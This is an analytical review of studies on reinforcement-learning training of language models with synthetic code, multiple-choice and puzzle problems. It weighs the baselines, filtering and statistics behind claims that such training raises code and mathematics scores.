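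For this control, the paper gives one training curve per method and reports the best point on each, which tends to inflate every score. The 1.4-point gap between the real problems and the variants could be chance. MagicBeanStalk's 3.9-point lead over the real problems is more convincing, mainly because the main runs show nearly the same lead.

The team also trained a second model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, on the MagicBeanStalk problems without filtering them again. Its average on the eight tests rose from 72.4% to 77.9%, which shows that the problems are useful to a model they were not made for. The team did not train this model on real problems for comparison, so the result does not show that the synthetic ones are better. The evaluation used a single attempt per question, and about five sixths of the rise came from the four short contests.

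### Whether the 81,000 real problems were a weak rival

These results cast doubt on the code comparison. Sancaktar and colleagues filtered their synthetic problems by the student's pass rate, but the paper describes no such filter for the 81,000 real ones. If the student always solved or always failed many of the real problems, the larger real set may have produced worse results because it was unfiltered.

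Filtering real contest problems is standard in other work. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a set of 11,636 problems from three contest sites. Keeping only the problems with scores between 0.2 and 0.9 over ten attempts left about 3,300, or 28%.

The missing filter could have a large effect because the number of training steps is fixed. Suppose again that 60% of the synthetic problems and 30% of the real ones give mixed groups. The share is then 43% in the combined set of 45,000 problems and 30% in the set of 81,000 real ones. The combined set would therefore produce 1.4 times as many useful groups in the same number of steps, even if a useful synthetic problem taught the model no more than a useful real one.

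Two other findings from the same study suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Under the same assumption, the run on synthetic problems alone would have had twice as many useful groups as the run on 25,000 real ones, yet it only matched that run on LiveCodeBench and did worse on medium questions. The number of useful groups therefore did not determine the result by itself, although the synthetic problems were also at a disadvantage because their format was less like the test's. And when the team matched the difficulty of the synthetic problems, those from random code still worked slightly better in the mixture than those from contest questions, so that difference must come from the content.

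The synthetic set was itself far from ideal, because its filter relied on a student much stronger than Qwen3-8B.

The mathematics results don't show how much a proper filter would have helped here. GPT-OSS 120B already solved over 80% of the problems in its real corpus on every attempt, so filtering mostly removed problems it had mastered. An 8-billion-parameter base model facing contest programming would have mastered fewer problems, and there would be more that it could never solve. It would also change quickly during training, so a filter applied only at the start would soon be out of date.

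The objection narrows the claim but does not refute it. Adding 20,000 synthetic problems helped Qwen3-8B more on code than adding about 56,000 apparently unfiltered real ones. It is unknown whether the synthetic problems would also help more than 20,000 real problems that Qwen3-8B itself sometimes solves. Two more runs on the existing data would be enough to find out.

### Fresh problems for a model that has stopped improving

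Both studies so far needed problems that already had checkable answers. *Golden Goose*, from January 2026, describes a way to make problems from text without such answers, such as proofs on a mathematics forum, textbook explanations and programs without tests. GPT-5 removes a few consecutive reasoning steps from the text and writes wrong alternatives in a similar style. The target model has to pick the passage that fills the gap, and the checker only compares its choice with the right option.

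One source text explains what happens when ammonia is added to a copper sulfate solution. The ammonia first reacts with water to give ammonium and hydroxide ions, and the hydroxide then helps form a solid that later dissolves. The problem leaves out the first equation. In one wrong option, ammonia reacts with hydroxide, which would use up the ion needed for the next step. To choose correctly, the model has to follow the reasoning before and after the missing equation.

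With three options, the model could usually find the answer by ruling out the others. With nine, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got mixed results on over 70% of the mathematics problems. When the model had to write the missing steps itself and a judge compared them with the original, it failed every attempt on more than 83% of the problems, largely because it ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from scratch.

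The resulting set has over 700,000 problems in mathematics, programming and science. Its makers tested it on models that had stopped improving on an existing mix of 136,000 problems from several fields. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already trained on that mix for more than 20,000 GPU-hours, and only about 25% of the problems were still ones it solved on some attempts but not others. Another 1,100 GPU-hours on the old mix raised its mathematics average by 0.63 points and its code average by 0.95. With the new problems added, the gains were 2.71 and 2.12 points.

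The larger Qwen3-4B-Instruct stopped improving much sooner, after about 300 steps.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 333 steps on the old mix | 71.7% | 53.5% | 64.4% |
| 156 more steps on the old mix | 70.4% | 53.9% | 62.9% |
| 270 more steps with new problems added | 73.8% | 55.7% | 66.8% |

The last two rows have different numbers of steps, which favours the new problems. In a fairer test, the researchers trained the original model for 200 steps, with and without the new problems. The run with the new problems was consistently ahead at the same number of steps.

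These results are good evidence that a stalled model can still learn from new material, but weaker evidence that the material should be synthetic, because the alternative was a set the model had little left to learn from. New real problems might have helped just as much. The science test, GPQA Diamond, is also multiple-choice, so practice with the format may explain part of the gain there. This would not apply to most of the mathematics and code tests, which require free-form answers.

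The share of problems with mixed results is a less reliable sign of quality here than in other studies. A model guessing at random among nine options would have at least one success and one failure in 16 attempts on about 85% of the problems (1 − (8/9)¹⁶ − (1/9)¹⁶). A multiple-choice problem can therefore produce updates even when the model has learned nothing about it. The risk of rewarding lucky guesses is much greater here than for the hard problems with numerical answers mentioned earlier.

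The same data added only 1.9 points in the table from Lu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Golden Goose*, because they used the published set without filtering it for GPT-OSS 120B. The 70% figure comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a model 80 times larger would probably choose the right option every time on many of the same problems. Lack of filtering also limited the gain from the real corpus in that table.

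GPT-OSS 120B's gain of 1.9 points is also not far below those of the other two models, especially if it comes from single attempts. The new problems added 2.2 points in mathematics to the stalled 4-billion-parameter model and 2.7 to the smaller one. GPT-OSS 120B's gain looks poor in the table because the model had not stalled, and other data could raise its score by 6 to 9 points. Filtering the multiple-choice problems for GPT-OSS 120B and training again would show how much of the shortfall comes from difficulty and how much from the format.

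### Contest programming without real problems

*X-Coder*, also first released in January 2026, trains only on synthetic problems instead of adding them to real ones. The researchers had a language model extract features, such as the algorithms involved, from 10,000 pieces of real contest code and combine compatible ones into new tasks. They discarded the roughly 37% of tasks that GPT-5 never solved, assuming that most were faulty. No real task, solution or test goes directly into the training set, but the features and the teacher models' knowledge still come from real material.

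The model first learns to imitate worked solutions that stronger reasoning models wrote for 200,000 tasks. It then trains with reinforcement learning on 40,000 tasks, where the reward rises with the share of tests a program passes. The table shows average scores on version 5 of LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 17.5% | 60.3% | 62.9% |
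| Qwen3-8B Base | 16.4% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11.8% | 42.7% | 47.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from imitation. Reinforcement learning adds between 2.6 and 5.1 points, but there is no matching run on real problems, so this gain is weak evidence about which kind of problem is better. The results of the imitation stage also depend heavily on which model wrote the solutions. With the same 200,000 tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 60.3% when trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and 43.1% when trained on shorter ones from another model.

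The one comparison with real problems trained models by imitation. A model trained on 28,000 tasks from OpenCodeReasoning, a large set built on real contest tasks, with about 26 solutions per task, scored 53.6%. A model trained on 25,000 synthetic tasks with eight solutions each scored 52.5%. It scored lower on easy questions (82.0% against 95.2%) but higher on hard ones (27.7% against 21.8%). With 200,000 synthetic tasks and one solution each, the overall score rose to 60.3%.

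A synthetic problem was about as useful as a real one, but the team could make eight times as many synthetic problems. That advantage may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the number of problems has mattered much less in studies than their difficulty and variety.

### New kinds of problem

Synthetic problems have a clearer advantage where very few human-written ones exist. *FrontierSmith* (He, Mang and colleagues, 2026) creates open-ended programming problems, which have many valid answers of varying quality. The method changes an ordinary contest problem so that no efficient way to find the best answer is known. One example starts with connecting a set of points using the least total length of cable, which a simple procedure solves exactly. Limiting the number of cables at each point makes large cases intractable, so programs are compared by the quality of their approximate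 answers.

A problem is useful for this purpose only if it can be approached in different ways. The team therefore samples ten solutions to each candidate problem and has a judge model estimate how often two of them use different core ideas. The team keeps the problems whose solutions differ most.

Two Qwen3.5 models were trained for 100 steps on each of several small training sets. FrontierCS scores programs from 0 to 100, and ALE-bench uses a performance rating from programming contests.

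| Training problems | 9B: FrontierCS | 9B: ALE-bench | 27B: FrontierCS | 27B: ALE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 327 | 7.7 | 353 |
| 200 ordinary contest problems | 5.4 | 397 | 11.2 | 529 |
| 172 human-written open-ended problems | 11.2 | 558 | 14.0 | 544 |
| 200 synthetic open-ended problems | 10.6 | 634 | 19.8 | 662 |

The ordinary contest problems come from the same collection as the seeds, so rewriting made problems from that collection much more useful for these tests. But the rewriting also changed the kind of task and replaced a pass-or-fail reward with a graded one. The team chose the 200 contest problems at random, so this baseline has the same weakness as an unfiltered set of real problems.

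The human-written open-ended problems are the better comparison, and the synthetic ones roughly match or beat them. The 172 human-written problems are the FrontierCS test itself, so models trained on them were tested on problems they had already seen. Even so, the 9-billion-parameter model scored only slightly higher on FrontierCS with them than with the synthetic set, and the 27-billion-parameter model scored lower. On ALE-bench, where neither set had this advantage, the synthetic problems led to higher scores for both models. ALE-bench has only ten tasks, though, and He and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each measure, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

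## Whether training on synthetic code problems raises mathematics scores

Researchers can measure the effect of synthetic code problems on mathematics scores against two baselines. Comparing with the untrained model tests whether training on code helps with mathematics, while comparing with a model trained on real code tests whether synthetic problems help more than real ones. Sancaktar and colleagues mainly compare with real code. Most other studies compare with the untrained model, where gains are easier to find.

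### Adding synthetic problems to real ones

The table shows how mathematics scores changed when the team added 20,000 induction problems to the 25,000 real problems. In an induction problem, the model has to write a program.

| Model | Seeds for the synthetic problems | Training runs per setting | MATH-500 and AIME 2024, compared with real problems alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | solved contest questions | 3 | higher |
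| Qwen2.5-32B Base | solved contest questions | 2 | higher |
| Qwen3-8B Base | solved contest questions | 3 | equal or slightly lower |
| Qwen3-8B Base | random code | 3 | equal or slightly lower |

Sancaktar and colleagues write in the abstract that synthetic problems improve mathematics "in most cases". This is true by model, since two of the three improved, but only half of the comparisons in the table show a gain. In the introduction they claim "consistent performance gains" on both code and mathematics, which the Qwen3-8B results contradict. Their summary of this experiment is more careful and lists mathematics gains only for Llama and Qwen2.5-32B. They describe only improved "trends" for the larger model, which had two runs per setting.

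It is unclear why Qwen3-8B is the exception. The choice of seed does not explain it, because neither kind helped. Being a base model does not explain it either, because Qwen2.5-32B is one too. Qwen3-8B's learning rate was 2.3 times as high as that of the other two models, and larger updates could weaken skills that the model does not practise in training. It is also the newest of the three and may have had less to gain from indirect practice. Both explanations are guesses that no run has tested.

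### Four task types instead of one

Qwen3-8B improved in mathematics when the synthetic problems became more varied. Sancaktar and colleagues trained it on 20,000 induction problems in one set of runs. In another, they used 5,000 problems of each of four types: induction, abduction (finding an input), deduction (predicting the output) and fuzzing (finding an input that exposes a fault). Neither set of runs used real problems.

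Training on four types of problems gave higher scores on both mathematics tests than training on induction problems alone. On LiveCodeBench, pass@1 was slightly lower but pass@10 was higher, and the model did not overfit to easy questions. Training on the four types also gave higher mathematics scores than training on 25,000 real problems.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the team compared the four-type set only with the 25,000 real problems. Training on the synthetic set gave higher mathematics scores and a higher pass@10 on LiveCodeBench, despite having 5,000 fewer problems. The team didn't train this model on induction problems alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether variety was the reason.

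Even for Qwen3-8B, several things changed at once. The problems came in more formats, and many looked more like calculation. Predicting an output means carrying out a program step by step, and finding an input for a known output is a little like solving an equation. The answers also differed in form, since an induction problem ends in a program while the other three types end in a value, as most mathematics questions do. The paper does not describe matching the four types for difficulty, so that may have differed too. The team did not train on 20,000 deduction problems alone, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

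### A model that sets its own code tasks

*Absolute Zero*, from May 2025, has more to offer on this point. In it, one model both proposes induction, abduction and deduction tasks and solves them, an arrangement known as self-play. The process starts from one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged, and then repeats four steps:

1. The model sees a few earlier tasks and writes a new program with an input for it. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
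2. Python runs the program. It rejects the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The model tries to solve the accepted tasks, and Python checks its answers.
4. One update trains the model in both roles.

The reward for proposing a task depends on r̄, the share of correct answers when the same model attempts it 8 times:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = 1 - \bar r \ \text{ if } \ 0 < \bar r < 1, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

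A task gets a reward of 0.875 if the model solves it once in eight attempts, 0.5 if the model solves it four times, and 0 if the model always or never solves it. The team says it aims for tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that are still solvable. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tried a reward that peaks at a 50% success rate instead. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%, so the preference for hard tasks does not seem to be a flaw in practice.

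One abduction task in the paper comes close to mathematics because, although the puzzle is written as code, the model solves it by arithmetic and trial and error. The program takes a list of numbers and a target, and computes the running totals of the list. It then looks for two totals that differ by the target and returns the earlier one. The model is given the output, 1, and has to find an input that produces it. It first tries the list 1, 2 with a target of 1, but the running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. After more attempts it finds the list 2, −1, 1, whose running totals are 2, 1 and 2. The last two differ by 1, and the earlier of them is 1.

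### What the large gains are compared with

The team trained two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the ordinary base model and the code-specialised Coder, and averaged each model's scores on six mathematics tests. For comparison, the team listed six models that other developers had trained on real code problems. AceCoder used 22,000 problems, and CodeR1 used either 2,000 or 12,000.

| Training | Starting model | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Change in points |
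|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | Base | 27.5% | 38.4% | +10.9 |
| *Absolute Zero* | Coder | 23.9% | 39.1% | +15.2 |
| AceCoder, learned reward | Coder | 23.9% | 27.5% | +3.6 |
| AceCoder, rule-based reward | Coder | 23.9% | 28.5% | +4.6 |
| AceCoder, learned reward | Instruct | 37.0% | 37.4% | +0.4 |
| AceCoder, rule-based reward | Instruct | 37.0% | 36.9% | −0.1 |
| CodeR1, 2,000 problems | Instruct | 37.0% | 35.6% | −1.4 |
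| CodeR1, 12,000 problems | Instruct | 37.0% | 33.5% | −3.5 |

The two self-play models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, while the six models trained on real code gained an average of 0.65. But four of those six started from the instruct model or a long-context version of it. The instruct model already scored 37.0%, close to where the self-play models ended. The two CodeR1 models started from the long-context version, for which the table has no score, so their score losses are uncertain.

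Only the two AceCoder runs on the Coder model started from the same model as a self-play run. They gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, while the self-play run gained 15.2. The difference is still large, and chance on the short AIME exams does not explain it, because those exams account for only 3.3 of the 15.2 points. On MATH-500 alone, the self-play model rose from 54.0% to 72.6%.

The table doesn't show that synthetic problems caused the difference. The AceCoder runs used program-writing tasks, while self-play also used tasks that involved predicting inputs and outputs. The training algorithms and rewards also differed. Self-play gave a reward of −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one, so it also trained the model to format its answers correctly. A fair test would train the same model with the same algorithm on real programs, using the same three task types.

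Much of the gain also seems to have come from ability the base models already had but seldom showed. After self-play, the two models scored only 1.4 and 2.1 points above the ordinary instruct model. Self-play brought the base model to 38.4%, close to the 38.5% that SimpleRL-Zoo got by training the same model on 8,500 mathematics problems.

Mathematics scores also rose at other model sizes. The Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 7.7, 15.2 and 22.8 points, and the team concludes that larger models benefit more. However, the 14-billion-parameter model started at 20.2%, below the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model is unlikely to have been worse at mathematics. If its low starting score had another cause, such as badly presented answers, its gain is inflated. After training, it was only 3.9 points ahead of the 7-billion-parameter model.

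Chae and colleagues tested the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Coder models on two programming tests and AIME, with many attempts per question. The self-play models had higher pass@k scores when k, the number of attempts, was small. When k was large, the models without self-play training caught up and scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Self-play thus seems to have made the models more reliable without widening the range of problems they could solve.

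### Variety or practice in calculation

The team also removed parts of the method, using the 7-billion-parameter base model.

| Version | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| Deduction only | 32.0% | 54.6% |
| Deduction and abduction | 33.3% | 54.2% |
| All three types, no earlier tasks shown to the proposer | 33.1% | 54.4% |
| All three types, training only as a solver | 36.0% | 54.8% |
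| Full method | 38.4% | 55.2% |

Training on output prediction alone, the task most like calculation, gave 4.5 of the 10.9 points. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on output prediction, without any training on mathematics, raised the average on five mathematics tests by up to 5.33 points. So practice in calculation probably helps with mathematics.

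Similarity to calculation does not explain the whole gain, though. Adding induction tasks, in which the model writes a program, raised the mathematics score by another 5.1 points, even though they are the least like calculation of the three types. With all three types in use, hiding earlier tasks from the model when it proposed new ones lowered the score by 5.3 points. The team suggests that seeing earlier tasks leads the model to write more varied ones.

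Each version seems to have been trained only once, and none used induction alone. The experiment by Sancaktar and colleagues partly fills that gap. In it, induction alone gave lower mathematics scores than four types together. Together, the two studies suggest that variety helps, since neither program writing nor output prediction did as well alone as in a mixture.

The table also shows that a model trained only as a solver gained 8.5 of the 10.9 points. Most of the benefit therefore came without training the model to propose better tasks, so it is reasonable for Sancaktar and colleagues to use a fixed teacher.

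### The same method on other starting models

Later studies used self-play on code as a baseline for their own methods and found much smaller gains from it. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports results for two newer base models. *OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025) tested two instruct models, with three training runs each and 16 answers per question. Each study averages scores over a different set of seven mathematics tests.

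| Starting model | Study | Before | After self-play on code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Base | *R-Diverse* | 42.6% | 46.4% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B Base | *R-Diverse* | 49.2% | 52.7% | +3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Kwan and colleagues | 25.6% | 26.7% | +1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Kwan and colleagues | 29.9% | 30.8% | +0.9 |

Researchers who promote a rival method have little reason to tune a baseline carefully, so these gains may be somewhat too low. But when Kwan and colleagues trained the two Llama models on 7,500 real mathematics problems, the models' averages rose by only 1.9 and 1.4 points. Self-play on code thus achieved about three fifths of the gain from training on mathematics directly, and the instruct models had little to gain from either method.

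The results were worse for two models that had already had extensive reasoning training. Kwan and colleagues tried self-play on code and a second self-play method on each model, and the mathematics average fell in three of the four cases. The double-digit gains on Qwen2.5 are therefore a poor guide to the results for models that have already had such training.

### Working out the answers to contest problems

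SCALER (Xu and colleagues, January 2026) turns programming problems into something closer to mathematics questions. The model gets the text of a contest problem and one input, and has to work out the answer itself instead of writing a program. For example, a contestant might write code to find the best total for any list of numbers, but the model gets one list and must state its best total.

Xu and colleagues keep only contest problems with a single correct answer that is a number, a list or a string. A language model then writes a generator for random inputs. Several known correct programs solve each test input, and if their answers differ, the generator fails the check. This produced 2,739 task types from 4,973 contest problems, with synthetic inputs and problem texts written by people.

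Xu and colleagues compared SCALER with training on two fixed collections of mathematics problems, MATH and DeepMath, at a similar training budget.

| Training | 1.7B: MATH-500 | 1.7B: AMC 2023 | 1.7B: AIME 2024 | 4B: MATH-500 | 4B: AMC 2023 | 4B: AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 29.2% | 3.3% | 66.4% | 44.7% | 8.8% |
| MATH, 7,500 problems | 75.6% | 50.8% | 15.2% | 86.2% | 70.6% | 24.2% |
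| DeepMath, 103,000 problems | 73.6% | 48.0% | 14.6% | 86.6% | 65.6% | 22.3% |
| SCALER | 75.8% | 49.5% | 12.9% | 84.4% | 75.0% | 27.3% |

Both models are Qwen3 base models, and AMC 2023 is an easier contest than the AIME. Xu and colleagues report the best overall average for SCALER at both sizes, but that average includes two tests of general reasoning. On the three mathematics tests alone, SCALER did about as well as training on mathematics itself. The smaller model averaged 46.1% with SCALER and 47.2% with MATH, and the larger one 62.2% with SCALER and 60.3% with MATH.

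This is the most favourable result for carry-over in any of these studies, but the comparison is uneven. Part of SCALER's scores comes from adjusting the difficulty during training, which was not used with the fixed collections. Training on mathematics problems with the same kind of adjustment might well have produced higher scores than SCALER's.

Xu and colleagues also trained on 8, 64, 512 and all 2,739 task types, and average scores rose with the number of types. In all these tasks, the model works out an answer from a text and an input, so the improvement came from more varied content rather than new formats.

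SCALER's success may simply reflect that almost any reinforcement learning improves a base model's mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a test of this on Qwen3-4B Base. One run used mathematics problems with checkable answers. Another used ordinary chat requests, and a second model scored the replies without reference answers. MATH-500 scores rose from 71.6% to 79.8% with mathematics training and to 79.2% with chat training. On AIME, the mathematics run scored slightly higher, at 14.3% against 11.7%.

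These gains came from better reasoning rather than better formatting. Before training, 26.6% of the model's MATH-500 answers had reasoning errors, and only 1.8% had sound reasoning in the wrong format. After training, between 19.6% and 21.6% had reasoning errors. This improvement did not require training on mathematics problems or code.

A gain over an untrained base model is therefore weak evidence that code practice in particular helps with mathematics. The four-type experiment is better evidence, even without exact scores, because it compares two sets of training problems on the same model.

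### When code training lowers mathematics scores

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the 12,000 real code problems that CodeR1 used.

| Test | Base: before | Base: after | Instruct: before | Instruct: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 56.4% | 50.8% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
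| Countdown | 1.1% | 0.0% | 24.4% | 22.6% |

In Countdown, the model must reach a target number by combining given numbers. Each AIME change amounts to one question, so MATH-500 is the main evidence.

Li and colleagues concluded from the base model's answers that training on code had made its output rigid. The model presented its answers inconsistently, and the checker often failed to extract them. If so, the model may not have become worse at mathematics. The instruct model had already learned to follow a requested format, which may have prevented this problem.

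Such effects can be large. In another of their experiments, the instruct model trained on logic puzzles scored 73.2% on MATH-500 when the template (the fixed wording around each question) matched the one used in training. It scored 1.8% with the usual Qwen template.

This explanation may also apply to Qwen3-8B in the experiments by Sancaktar and colleagues. This base model gained nothing in mathematics from additional program-writing problems, but it improved when three quarters of the synthetic problems required a value instead of a program. But Qwen2.5-32B is also a base model and improved with program-writing problems, so the distinction between base and instruct models can't explain all the results.

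Studies differ even on the direction of the effect. In the *Absolute Zero* comparison, the CodeR1 model trained on these 12,000 problems scored 74.0% on MATH-500, below the instruct model's 76.4%. Li and colleagues found a rise from 69.0% to 72.0%. The starting models were not quite identical, but the two studies' scores for the untrained instruct model also differ by 7.4 points, so differences in testing can be larger than the effect of training.

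Li and colleagues also added the code problems to other training data for the base model. Its average on the three tests was 47.5% with mathematics problems alone and 47.2% with code added. With mathematics and puzzles it was 49.7%, and adding code made no difference. Real code problems therefore did not help a model that was already training on mathematics. These studies did not test whether varied synthetic code would do better in such a mixture.

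### Carry-over from mathematics to code

In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues measured carry-over from code to mathematics and from mathematics to code, but for choosing solutions instead of writing them. They gave Qwen3-1.7B problems with up to 16 candidate solutions each, some right and some wrong, and rewarded it for choosing a correct one. They trained one version on mathematics and another on code. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct when Qwen3-1.7B had also written the candidates. The mathematics column averages AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a 2025 HMMT contest.

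| Training | Mathematics | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 34.7% |
| Choosing mathematics solutions | 51.8% | 36.5% |
| Choosing code solutions | 42.6% | 36.8% |

Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that mathematics training helps code more than code training helps mathematics. This is true when each gain is compared with the gain from training on the tested subject itself. On code, mathematics training produced about four fifths of the gain that code training did, while on mathematics, code training produced only a third of the gain that mathematics training did. In percentage points, however, code training helped more, raising the mathematics score by 4.7 points, while mathematics training raised the code score by 1.7. The two measures also give opposite orders with candidates from two larger models.

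The study is therefore weaker evidence against carry-over from code to mathematics than its conclusion suggests. The code training was also less effective overall, raising even code scores by only 2.1 points. It used 8 rollouts per problem, while the mathematics training used 16. Toshniwal and colleagues also point out that a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests, so some of the code rewards were wrong. Having the model predict a program's output would avoid that problem, but their code training did not include such tasks.

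## What puzzle training and theory say about why skills carry over

Many programming problems contain mathematics, so it is hard to tell what a model has carried over from code. Logic puzzles allow a cleaner test. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles alone and tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level questions. The share of questions it solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) rose from 16% to 36%.

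### Four puzzles and no mathematics

The starting model was a version of OLMo 3 that had been trained to follow instructions but not yet with reinforcement learning. Its earlier training had included a good deal of mathematics, so only the later training was free of it. The puzzles were Bridges, Pattern, Undead and Galaxies, from Simon Tatham's collection. In Bridges, the player connects islands so that each one has the number of bridges marked on it.

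The starting model solved none of the test puzzles, so reinforcement learning would have had almost no successes to build on. The team therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on correct worked solutions from DeepSeek's reasoning model. It then ran reinforcement learning twice from the same fine-tuned model, once with the ordinary reward and once with a bonus for unusual correct solutions. Both runs used 8 rollouts per puzzle and gave partial credit for partly correct boards.

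| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard: pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard: pass@32 | AIME 2025: pass@1 | AIME 2025: pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| After fine-tuning on puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| After reinforcement learning, ordinary reward | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, with bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

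Fine-tuning on a teacher model's puzzle solutions nearly tripled pass@1 on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning added at most 2.6 points. The starting model wrote short answers, and the worked solutions taught it to reason at length. DeepSeek almost certainly trained the teacher on mathematics too, so the puzzle solutions may also have passed on habits that suit mathematics. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), by contrast, the gains on external mathematics tests came from reinforcement learning, not imitation.

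On OlymMATH-Hard, the gains from reinforcement learning are less certain than they look in the table. In 3,200 attempts, the fine-tuned model gave 86 correct answers, the model trained with the ordinary reward gave 91, and the one trained with the bonus gave 104. The ordinary model therefore gave only five more correct answers than the fine-tuned model, though they were spread over more problems. The bonus model solved 16 problems that the ordinary model had not, but failed on 9 that the ordinary model had solved. Chance alone would split these 25 problems at least this unevenly about 23% of the time. The team also chose the bonus run's checkpoint by its mathematics score. Chance and checkpoint selection could explain the separate steps of six and seven points, but not the full rise from 16% to 36%.

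### Which habits carried over

To find out what had changed, Maniparambil and colleagues cut each answer into pieces of 80 to 250 tokens, at paragraph breaks and at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Two language models sorted 35,000 pieces into nine kinds: planning, setting up notation, listing cases, proposing a hypothesis, computing, checking, backtracking, summarising, and everything else. They agreed on 86% of a held-out sample. A small model trained to imitate them then labelled the remaining answers. Its F1 score against their consensus was 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

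The table gives averages per answer on OlymMATH-Hard. The last column gives the length of the longest unbroken run of pieces that set up, compute or check something.

| Stage | Hypotheses | Backtracking | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 2.02 | 0.41 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.59 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| With bonus | 1.20 | 0.41 | 4.1 |

The word "suppresses" in the paper's title refers to the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning, which made hypotheses 70% rarer and backtracking 80% rarer. Both were still more common than in the starting model, so reinforcement learning had cut back habits that fine-tuning had just introduced. On the training puzzles, the drop was 95% to 98%. The team attributes this to the model having learned to choose the right approach to these puzzles at once, so that detours seldom changed the outcome. Committing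 to the first approach does more harm in hard mathematics, where that approach often fails.

One problem asks for the smallest value of (2 + 5y)(3x + z)(x + 3y)(2z + 5)/(xyz) for positive x, y and z. In one attempt, the model trained with the ordinary reward applied the inequality a + b ≥ 2√(ab) to each of the four factors, which gives a lower bound of 480. It found that the bound cannot be reached, since z would have to be both 3.6 and 2.5, but answered 480 anyway. The bonus model first guessed that x, y and z are equal, which gives 784. It then found that this point fails the conditions for a minimum, so it dropped the guess and solved the equations properly. The correct answer is 241 + 44√30, or about 482.

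The bonus works by comparing correct rollouts on the same puzzle. For each one, the algorithm takes the 100 tokens that the fine-tuned model would have found least likely and averages their negative log-probabilities. It then measures how far that average lies from the group's mean in standard deviations, caps the result z at ±2, and adjusts the reward:

$$R' = R + 0.1\,z$$

A correct solution can therefore earn up to 0.2 more than the normal reward if it is unusual, and up to 0.2 less if it is very typical. Wrong solutions get no bonus for originality.

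It is less clear that the restored habits caused the extra successes. On the 16 problems that only the bonus model solved, it gave 24 correct answers, and just 3 of them had a hypothesis and backtracking close together. Of the 488 failed attempts, 8 did. The combination was about eight times as common in successes as in failures, but that ratio depends on only three correct answers.

*SPIRAL* (2025), which trained models by having them play simple games against themselves, also found that habits carry over selectively. The models worked through cases about as often in their mathematics answers as in their games (71% and 72%), but calculated expected values much less often (28% and 78%). This selectivity is desirable, since most mathematics problems involve cases and few require expected values.

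### Hundreds of generated puzzle types

Four puzzles give a model a narrow range of practice. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write many more task types from about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "truth table". For each type, Claude wrote a Python program that generates puzzles at an adjustable difficulty, puts them into words using a template, and checks answers. A judge model reviewed the programs. The team then removed any type whose puzzles did not become harder for Claude as the difficulty setting rose, which left 418 types and 16,000 training puzzles.

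One type of puzzle asks for the path with the smallest sum through a grid of numbers, from top left to bottom right, moving only right or down. The paper's example grid has the rows 2 7 3 1, 5 1 8 4, 3 6 2 9 and 1 4 7 2. Always stepping to the smaller neighbour gives a sum of 25, but going down the left edge and then along the bottom gives the minimum of 24, so the solver has to look ahead.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After training on the puzzles |
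|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (23 reasoning tasks) | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 14.0% |

The AIME gain is little more than one question in 30, but it is averaged over 128 attempts per question, so sampling luck explains little of it. Some of the GSM8K gain may come from practice with the answer format, because the test prompt specified the same format the model had used in training. The puzzles are also less strictly separated from mathematics than those in the four-puzzle study, since the keywords include "number theory" and "geometry". He and colleagues compared short descriptions of the puzzles and the GSM8K questions and found only modest similarity.

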